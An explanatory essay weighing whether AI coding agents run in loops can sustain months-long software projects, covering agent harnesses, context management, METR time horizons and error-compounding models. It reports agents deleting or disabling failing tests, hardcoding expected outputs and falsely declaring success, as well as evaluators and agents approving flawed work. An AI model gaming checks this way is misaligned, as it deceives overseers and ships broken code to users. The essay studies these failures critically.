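# Can AI coding agents running in a loop match skilled engineers on long software projects?

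## What the question asks and how a coding agent works in a loop

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, which lets it work on software without a person approving each step. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known examples. The agent works in a cycle called the agentic loop. The model chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This continues until the model stops or something else stops it. These agents now finish many self-contained tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

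People disagree about whether that amounts to carrying a project for months. A long-horizon project is software work that would take a skilled person weeks or months and in which later work depends on earlier decisions. Some people expect agents to complete such projects as a long series of day-sized tasks. Others think that agents lose track of the decisions as they accumulate. Still others say it depends on how well anyone can check the work. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "match" and "skilled engineer" mean, because an agent can equal a freelancer on a two-day job and still be a poor choice to look after a product.

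### One bug, step by step

The model on its own produces only text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries out the model's requests and manages the record of the session. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers, follows one small code fix through the whole loop.

The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. The harness puts this request in a longer text, the prompt, along with standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model first replies with a tool call, a request in a fixed format, to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, and three fail.

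The harness adds that output to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. The model requests two files, the login code and its tests. Next it requests an edit to the login code and another test run, and all three tests pass. The model then reports the fix to the user in one sentence. That reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The repair took four turns, three with tools and one without. If the user had capped the session at two tool-using turns, it would have ended before the edit.

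GitHub's agent works the same way, and GitHub describes the program that runs the loop as "purely mechanical". When the model's output requests tools, the program runs them and calls the model again. The model's output also determines when the loop ends. GitHub's software always sends an "idle" signal at that point, but it sends a "task complete" signal only if the model has marked the task complete. Neither signal depends on an outside check of the work. In the login example, the passing tests give good reason to believe the model's report, but the loop would have ended the same way if the model had skipped the last test run and written the same sentence.

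The agent could also read the tests, and it could have changed them with its editing tool. Researchers who score agents therefore often use hidden tests, which are automatic checks of the finished code that the agent cannot see while it works.

Users can stop the loop by limiting the number of turns or the money spent. Anthropic's toolkit sets neither limit by default, and the guide warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Users can also block particular tools. If the model tries to use a blocked tool, it receives a refusal instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

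### What happens when the context window fills

Each pass through the loop makes the prompt longer. Bolin (2026), who works at OpenAI, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the Codex harness sends the model the whole conversation every time. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. By the hundredth step, a single request holds 200,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together total about 10 million, because the total grows with the square of the number of steps. Reusing earlier computation for the unchanged start of the prompt makes the amount of computation grow roughly linearly, but it doesn't shorten the prompt. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once, and a single turn with hundreds of tool calls can exhaust it.

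Bigger context windows help less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which models recall the contents of the window less accurately as it fills. The article attributes this to the way a model relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, and to training data that contained more short texts than long ones. The decline is gradual and smaller in some models than others, but an agent may work badly well before its window is full.

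The most common remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The summary may omit details that matter later. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request.

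Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MeM*, point out that an agent can usually discard a long error log at any time, while code it read at the start may be essential near the end. Their results suggest how much the choice of what to keep matters. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, a small open model fixed 51.6% with a window of 256,000 tokens and 38.6% with 32,000. When a stronger model decided what to compress and wrote the summaries, the small model fixed 58.4% in the 32,000-token window, more than it had with the larger, unmanaged one. Some of that gain may come from the stronger model's own reasoning, since it also assessed progress and the work remaining.

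An agent can also get round the limit by writing its plan and progress to notes files and reading them back later. At the AI Engineer conference (2026), Anthropic staff described a first agent that turns a vague request into a feature list, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository (a store of every saved version of the code). Flags record which features pass their tests. flyingpenguin's blog post *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents* quotes Anthropic's comparison to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift, and objects that the remedy amounts to structured note-taking.

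*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how much note-taking helps a coding agent. It kept the model fixed and added records of the agent's current hypothesis, its findings and decisions, the links it had discovered between parts of the code, and the approaches that had repeatedly failed. It also added a search for code that a change might affect. On 37 chains of related bugs, each chain in one codebase, the share of bugs fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%. But the number of regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work, also rose from 16 to 23.

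A more drastic method is to clear the window and start a new session with a handoff document. Anthropic needed this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early when it estimated that the window was nearly full. Starting new sessions fixed the problem after summaries had failed to. The next model, Opus 4.5, did not have the problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" for that model. Findings about what agents cannot do over long sessions, and the workarounds for those limits, can go out of date within one model release. Anthropic now also keeps a full log of each session outside the window, so that the model can fetch earlier events that a summary left out.

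### Single sessions, restarts and teams of agents

The simplest arrangement is one session that runs from the request to the final message, with compaction when the window fills. The login repair was one such session, and Anthropic has run whole application builds this way.

The "Ralph" loop, which the programmer Geoffrey Huntley named after a character in *The Simpsons*, takes the opposite approach. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley reduces it to one line of script that keeps giving the same prompt to a new session. The project's memory is in its files, so each session starts from the code as the last one left it. It reads the specifications and a prioritised plan, picks the most important item and does only that. It then runs the tests for that item, updates the plan and saves the code. Tests, type checkers and other automatic checks reject bad code before the next session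 builds on it, which Huntley calls back pressure. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a programmer can build a working version of such a system in an evening, and that most of what the large companies have added makes it recoverable, secure and easier to observe.

Huntley claims that the method could replace most outsourcing for new projects, and used it to have Claude build a programming language called CURSED. He acknowledges several problems. In a session, Claude may miss an existing function when searching the code and write it again. Some mornings the code does not compile, and he has to decide whether to fix it or discard the night's work. His specification once defined a keyword in two contradictory ways, and he took a month to notice. He also watched the output for recurring mistakes, adjusted the prompt, and deleted the plan several times. The loop ran without anyone approving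 each step, but Huntley supervised it closely, and any assessment of its results should take his work into account.

A third arrangement splits the work into separate roles. Anthropic built a harness with a planner that expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that clicks through the running application as a user would. The evaluator is separate because agents tend to praise their own work. In one comparison, a single agent and the harness received the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, at more than twenty times the cost. The comparison used only one request and was judged by the engineer who designed the harness, so it illustrates the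 approach but is weak evidence of how well it works. The evaluator also needed several rounds of tuning, because early versions found real faults and then approved the work anyway.

Hundreds of agents are difficult to coordinate. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. At first, agents of equal rank shared a file in which each claimed its next task. They held their claims for too long, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. After Cursor changed the claiming system, the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe edits. Cursor then had planners create tasks and workers complete them, while a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This system worked much better and ran for weeks, although Lin writes that the agents still needed periodic fresh starts to keep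 them from drifting.

### What engineers do over months

Even Huntley separates writing code from the rest of the job. In the podcast interview *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, he argues that software development is effectively dead as a profession, while software engineering matters more than ever. The distinction is easier to see by imagining the login code a few months later.

Suppose an online shop wants customers to stay logged in for a month. Later, a new security rule requires customers to enter an extra code when they log in from a new device. Programmers call these demands requirements, and requirements change, often in ways the first version of the software did not allow for. An engineer can meet the new rule quickly by copying the login code and altering the copy, but the shop must then update both versions whenever something changes. This extra future work is called technical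 debt. Engineers reduce it by refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

Meanwhile, the old behaviour has to keep working. The shop's phone app may depend on the exact format of the login code's reply, even though auth.ts may contain no reference to the app. Zou and colleagues describe a similar case where a change to a data-loading function affects both a service and a command-line program, and an agent may update the service but overlook the program.

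Tests catch part of this. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) set agents twenty tasks that covered building from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and refactoring, and tested both the new behaviour and behaviour that already worked. The agents, which ran on a mix of models from 2025 and early 2026, passed on average more than 98% of the checks on existing behaviour, but they broke at least one of those checks in 12% to 30% of runs. On a project with hundreds of changes, even a small rate of breakage per change adds up unless somebody repairs the damage.

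Before a change reaches customers, its author usually submits it for review as a pull request, which a maintainer then merges or rejects. The maintainer considers whether the change works and whether the team will want to keep and support it. A release puts a batch of merged changes into use, sometimes in stages so that a fault affects few people at first. If customers suddenly cannot log in, for example, the team has an incident. Someone has to find the cause quickly, decide whether to go back to the previous version, and later prevent it from happening again.

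Engineers also decide what not to build. A fifth way to log in may cost more to maintain than it brings in, and the right response may be to talk with whoever asked for it. A guest interviewed by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, urged engineers to develop more business and product sense about what to build. *Coding Agents*, a survey with figures up to early 2026, divides the work into an inner loop of writing a function or fixing a bug, and an outer loop of understanding vague requirements and breaking features into parts. It treats the inner loop as largely solved for well-specified tasks and the outer loop as still hard. Models have improved since then, but the division is still useful.

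### Four meanings of "match"

In the narrowest sense, an agent matches an engineer by finishing one long task. It receives a written request and some starting code, works for hours, and hands over a result that somebody tests. A model's time horizon measures this ability as the length of task it can complete, counted in the time a skilled human would need. The task ends when the agent hands over the code, so a clumsy design doesn't count against the agent if the code passes the test.

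Rebuilding a known program can involve far more code and still leave less to decide, because other people settled most of what the program should do years ago. An agent might translate a program into another programming language, or write its own version of familiar software such as a web browser. It can usually check its work thousands of times against an oracle, an independent source of right answers such as the original program or an official test suite. The model may also have seen the original code in training, a problem known as contamination. A successful rebuild is good evidence that agents can keep a large body of code consistent with a fixed target.

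An agent making many dependent changes has no fixed target. Each change starts from the code the agent left behind, including its shortcuts and the tests it broke. If it stored login sessions in an awkward place in the first change, the tenth has to work around that. Experiments so far only approximate this. Zou and colleagues gave the agent all the bugs in a chain in one request, so it knew from the start what was coming, whereas a maintainer seldom knows this.

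Owning a product means deciding which changes to make, handling releases and incidents, and bearing the consequences of being wrong. A test suite can't show whether the shop was right to refuse the fifth login method. The evidence would have to come from months of use: how often the product failed, what it cost to run and change, and whether it did what its users needed.

An agent that succeeds in one of these senses may still fail in another. It could rebuild a million-line program but handle the tenth small change to a modest one badly, or maintain a small product competently but be unable to write a browser.

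### Which skilled engineer

"Skilled engineer" is also ambiguous. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains how it times people on its tasks. It hires professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are skilled by ordinary standards but new to the specific work they are given. METR keeps the tasks self-contained to be fair to both people and agents, and says that a two-hour task means two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little context, not for someone who already knows the project.

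A maintainer can be much faster than a contractor. The person who wrote the shop's login code might recognise the bug from the error message and fix it in five minutes, while a capable contractor would spend an hour finding the right file. If an agent fixes the bug, it has done an hour's work compared with the contractor but only five minutes' work compared with the maintainer. The contractor is the natural comparison for a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer, and the maintainer is the natural one for a company deciding whether it still needs its own team. How to choose between them in a test is a separate question.

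The two comparisons also diverge over months. A contractor who stays for half a year becomes a maintainer and learns much that nobody wrote down, such as why the team abandoned the obvious design, which customer depends on an odd feature, and which part of the code breaks when touched. An agent that starts afresh from files has the code, the tests and any notes from earlier sessions. The argument that agents lose their understanding of a project starts from what those files leave out.

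## The case that agents can match skilled engineers

People who expect agents to match skilled engineers think those files can hold enough. They argue that engineers can write down most of what they know about a program or turn it into tests, and that an agent that reads the notes and runs the tests could then change the program safely without remembering anything. They also point to the low price of agents' work, to forecasts that turned out too low, and to how much the AI companies already delegate to their own agents.

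### Notes and tests in place of memory

For example, a maintainer may remember that the shop's phone app depends on the exact format of the login code's reply. An agent in a new session won't have that information, but if the project has a test that compares the reply with the format the app expects, the agent will find out that it has broken the format as soon as it runs the tests. Compilers, which translate source code into a form a computer can run, catch simpler mistakes. If an agent renames a function, the compiler for many languages will list the places that still use the old name. Engineering teams already rely on checks like these because people forget things and change jobs.

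Ajeya Cotra of METR adds, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. She points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the result of the last. A day's work on a small browser game divides a little better, though the pieces keep affecting one another. A month of work divides quite well, since one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel, and the team may benefit from having to write a plan. Projects that take years nearly always have milestones and several people working in parallel. On this account, most big software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. Agents that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks might then be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. Some would plan and assign the work, others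 would do it, and with good records none of them would have to understand the whole project.

Cotra doubts this will fully work. People on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that their task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might take two months. Tests have a similar weakness, since they cover only what somebody thought to check. If nobody wrote a test for the phone app, an agent can break it and still pass every test.

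She answers that agents can keep far more records than people can. An engineer who documents every decision has less time to build anything, while an agent can do it quickly and without losing patience. Agents can also add a test after each failure, so that the next agent doesn't repeat it. This answer is good for faults that somebody notices, but weaker for a design that gets a little harder to change each month, because no test fails when that happens.

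### What cheap work can buy

A company can start a hundred agents in the evening and stop them in the morning, and their work is getting cheaper. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, customers paid 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

Low prices can make up for unreliability. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time. If five attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Few companies would pay five engineers to do the same job and keep only one result, but running an agent five times may be cheaper than hiring one engineer. A company could also pay for a second agent to review each change and a third to write more tests.

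The calculation assumes that the attempts fail for unrelated reasons and that a person or program can pick out the good one. Five copies of a model may all misread an ambiguous request in the same way, and a reviewer built on that model may misread it too. Even the separate evaluator in Anthropic's three-part harness was too lenient at first.

Cheaper agents don't make people's time any cheaper. According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic monitors its own agents for dangerous behaviour with an automatic system that flags about 100,000 session records a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. A company that reviewed code this way would rely on automatic review for nearly all of it.

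Supporters can reply that the attempts don't have to be copies of each other. A company can use models from different developers, give reviewing agents different instructions, and tune those agents on faults they missed, as Anthropic did with its evaluator. Human reviewers also miss things, so agents only have to do better than ordinary human review. Extra attempts are an advantage over a single engineer when a dependable test exists, but otherwise they mostly give people more code to judge.

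### Code that is cheap to replace

Bad code might also matter less if agents' work is cheap. Suppose the shop's copied login code adds half a day of work to every later change. An engineer would probably tidy it up before long. If an agent can do the extra work for a few dollars, there is much less need to remove the copy.

Fast rewriting also limits how much technical debt can harm a project. A team can put up with tangled code until working around it takes more effort than replacing it. If a replacement takes days rather than years, the team can take many more shortcuts. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, each of which would have taken a person many weeks or months. The programmer Jarred Sumner moved the Bun project to another programming language in 11 days by supervising Claude. Huntley already treats code as disposable when he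 throws away a night's work.

But writing the code is only part of the work of replacing a program. An old program contains years of small decisions, many of them undocumented, and customers depend on some of them. The team has to find out which ones, move the data, and find any differences between the old and new programs before users do. If the team translates the program piece by piece, the replacement may also keep the awkward design that made the old one hard to change.

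A team can check much of this by sending the same requests to the old and new versions of the program and comparing the replies, which would expose a change in the format that the phone app needs. This works as long as the new version should do what the old one did. The comparison can't show whether the new version handles the extra security code correctly, because the old version never asked for one.

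Technical debt slows agents down as well as people. Two copies of the login code take up more of the context window than one, and an agent may fix the first and overlook the second. These extra mistakes offset some of the savings from cheap changes. The browser, the compiler, the game and Bun were also single builds or rewrites. They are evidence that a first replacement can be cheap, but they provide little evidence of the running cost of a product that a team replaces repeatedly.

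### Forecasts that were too low

Cotra's forecasts show how quickly expectations have changed. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the trend since 2019 continued, the figure would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Progress seemed to have sped up recently, so Cotra raised her central guess to 24 hours, with a 20% chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40.

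Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In March Cotra wrote that the January forecast already seemed much too conservative, and guessed that agents' time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR's set had few very long tasks, the human times for many of those were estimates, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks impressed her more. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of those reliably.

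*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models were still gaining quickly in skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills had become harder to measure. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, so a time horizon measured on it isn't directly comparable with the figures Cotra was predicting. Cotra had warned in March that METR might struggle to create tasks hard enough to measure the year's later models. The November results therefore don't show which of her forecasts was better. They do show that some abilities are still growing exponentially, although models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR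 asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Others have made similar corrections. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of them moved his central estimate from late 2029 to mid 2028.

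Some of the sceptics' evidence is also dated. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) has since found signs that newer models do speed programmers up. It now has trouble repeating the trial because so many programmers don't want to work without AI.

Forecasts have also erred in the other direction. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* discussed why AI might have reached an eight-hour time horizon by then, and noted that it had not. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. These episodes are reasons to distrust confident claims about what agents will be unable to do next year, but they are not direct evidence that agents can look after a project for months.

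*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the use of such trends altogether. It compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use agents. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This criticism applies to the extrapolations, and METR's measurements could be accurate for the tasks it used. But work inside a company is messier than a self-contained test and closer to what an engineer does on a long project.

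### What AI companies already delegate

Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to a Chinese news report on its amended stock-market filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, the company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

The 90% figure measures who wrote the code, but it doesn't measure who made the decisions. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to keep shop customers logged in for a month, rejects the first version because its design would break the phone app, explains what to do instead, and accepts the second version. Claude's share of the code is 100%, and it would also have been 100% if the engineer had accepted the first version without looking, even though the engineer made the most important decision by rejecting it. At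 Anthropic, engineers mostly direct and review the work.

The volume of code is a poor guide to useful output too. When the increase was eightfold, in the second quarter, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged that the figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what it meant for Anthropic's researchers. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output is

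output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that the researcher used to spend on coding. If β is one half and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa then allows for AI writing more lines to do the same job. In METR's early trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a factor of about 1.8, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Some of the extra code may also be worth very little. Kwa's colleagues have used agents to build a viewer for the links between a project's tasks, for example, which they would never have written by hand. His best guess is a factor of about 2.5, which other people at METR dispute.

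Anthropic's measure of research work comes closer to measuring autonomy. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

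To get this figure, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 pieces of work from its internal records and sorted them into a tree of categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. According to IT之家, Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Using Claude to judge how much AI does is an obvious weakness, because Anthropic itself found that agents tend to praise their own work. Self-reported figures can also understate what AI can do. In May 2026 METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

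METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside examination so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

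This surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training, and AI assistance doesn't increase its supply. Her rough calculation gives a factor of about 10, and Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Kwa's estimate from July was a quarter of that. Neither calculation is a measurement, and the two rest on different assumptions, though models also improved in between.

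METR's main estimate also has limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The benchmarks mostly contain well-defined tasks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

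Even if the estimate is right, it compares Anthropic's staff today with its staff when they had weaker agents. It is good evidence that engineers accomplish much more with agents than without them, but it does not show how the agents would do on their own.

Supporters reply that the engineers' role is shrinking quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, although Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited the company's figures. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation ratings and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But such a forecast adds up separate tasks, so Claude could lead the work in all 378 categories while people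 still decided what to build next, noticed when an earlier decision had been a mistake, and dealt with the consequences.

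## The case that agents in a loop cannot sustain a project

People who doubt that agents can sustain a project mostly accept that agents write good code on short tasks. They object that an early mistake stays in the code and later work builds on it, perhaps without the agent ever noticing. They also think that engineers understand a program in ways its files don't record, and that a codebase slowly gets worse when whoever maintains it lacks that understanding.

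### How small errors add up

Suppose a project takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, and a single failure ruins the project. The chance that the whole project succeeds is then pⁿ. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right has about a 60% chance of completing ten steps and about a 0.6% chance of completing a hundred.

By that standard people would never finish anything either. Engineers make mistakes every day, and compilers, tests and colleagues catch most of them. If an agent and its checks catch and fix nine errors in ten, only 0.5% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of success rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. More generally, if a share e of the steps go wrong and the checks catch a share c of those errors,

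chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

Catching nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as cutting the agent's error rate to a tenth. Halving the error rate without any checks would raise the chance of success only from 0.6% to 8%. So the two sides could agree on how often agents make mistakes but disagree about whether agents can finish a project, because they expect different numbers of mistakes to go unnoticed.

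Checks also have to catch a larger share of errors as projects get longer. With the same agent and the same checks, a project of 1,000 steps has a 0.7% chance of success. To bring that back to 61%, the checks would have to catch 99 errors in 100. Tests that work well for a day's task may therefore miss too many errors over a year.

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes they notice. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only two. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early. Both models are old, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the counts indicate only the direction of change.

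Most errors don't ruin a project, and a team can often repair a serious one months later, so the formula is too pessimistic about single errors. But it also assumes that errors are unrelated, which makes it too optimistic. An agent that misunderstands how the online shop stores login sessions may repeat the mistake in every feature that uses them, and write tests that share the misunderstanding. Late repairs also take more work. Correcting the session format takes minutes on the first day, but once ten features depend on it, the agent may have to change all ten and could introduce a new error each time.

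### A half-life for agents

It isn't obvious what counts as one step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring work in human time. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, and for a task of length t,

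chance of success = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, and a 3% chance of getting through the week. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it again the next day and call the result a two-day project.

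The length of task that an agent completes with probability p is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5, where T₅₀ is its 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about one seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. It would have practically no chance of finishing six months of one person's work, or about 1,000 hours, in one attempt.

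But horizons keep growing. They had been doubling about every seven months when Ord wrote, and he calculated that at that pace the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about four years after. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take another two years. METR's estimates then rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, so these gaps may be shorter. A constant hazard rate makes long projects much harder than short tasks, but it gives no reason to think agents will never be able to complete them.

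### Where the half-life model fails

The model also makes a prediction that readers can compare with METR's measurements. Ord quotes the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays those for GPT-5, and METR (2026) gives those for Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from a constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
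| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | nearly 4 hours |

The prediction was close for the first model and far too high for the last. Some of the gap comes from how METR fits its curve. If a model fails a few tasks that should take seconds, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. Even then, the 80% horizon is only about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the agent is less reliable on moderately long tasks than a half-life would suggest.

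Hamilton (2026) found a likely reason by letting the hazard change during a task. His curve, rewritten in terms of the 50% horizon, is

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail in each minute the longer it has worked without failing. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for recent ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who gave up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

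The correction raises agents' predicted success on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the measurements. Under a constant hazard, an agent has a 0.1% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. With a k of 0.6, it has a 6% chance, while a person with the same 50% horizon and a k of 0.37 would have a 20% chance. So an agent that equals an engineer on a day's work might still fall behind on a two-week job.

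That difference between people and agents may mean that people are better at correcting their own mistakes, but it may also arise because METR's human data combine people of different ability. The weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones remain, so the group's hazard falls even if each person's is constant. Ord raised this possibility himself, and pointed out that combining easy and hard tasks could affect the figures for agents in a similar way.

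Repeated runs suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on the task. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success in each run, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Many failures must therefore come from particular things the model can't do, and multiplying probabilities describes those poorly. This also weakens the optimists' case for cheap repeated attempts, because retrying doesn't help when the same obstacle stops the model every time.

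Nobody knows how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts that length at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, although the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Neither curve covers what happens after a failure, when a real project continues and somebody may notice the fault later.

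### Work that only looks finished

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026) that most stories of agents working alone for days are stories of "silent failing". The agent fails at a task, declares success and carries on, often without anyone noticing, and later tasks build on the broken result. Agents sometimes hide a failure by deleting the test that exposes it, removing the test from the build, or writing code that returns the exact answer the test expects.

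In the online shop, for example, a test might check that changing a password logs the customer out on every other device. An agent adding logins that last a month breaks this feature, deletes the test and reports that it has finished. In the next session, another agent sees that every test passes and adds a "secure my account" button that works by changing the password. The second agent has done its own task correctly, but when a customer whose account has been stolen presses the button, the thief stays logged in.

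Doubters give silent failure so much weight because it reduces c, the share of errors that the checks catch. The agentic loop offers little protection, since it ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is sound. If agents removed one failing test in ten, a team could still have a large and growing test suite that passed every night.

Gorman accepts that some people who report long unattended runs are sincere, but he suspects that some of them steer the agent without realising it. He compares this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Where he is satisfied that nobody intervened, he says mutation testing usually shows a high chance that the code has faults its owner doesn't know about. Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes to a program, such as turning "less than" into "greater than", and counts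 how many the tests fail to catch. He also says the web browser built by Cursor's agents and the C compiler built by Anthropic's agents didn't work.

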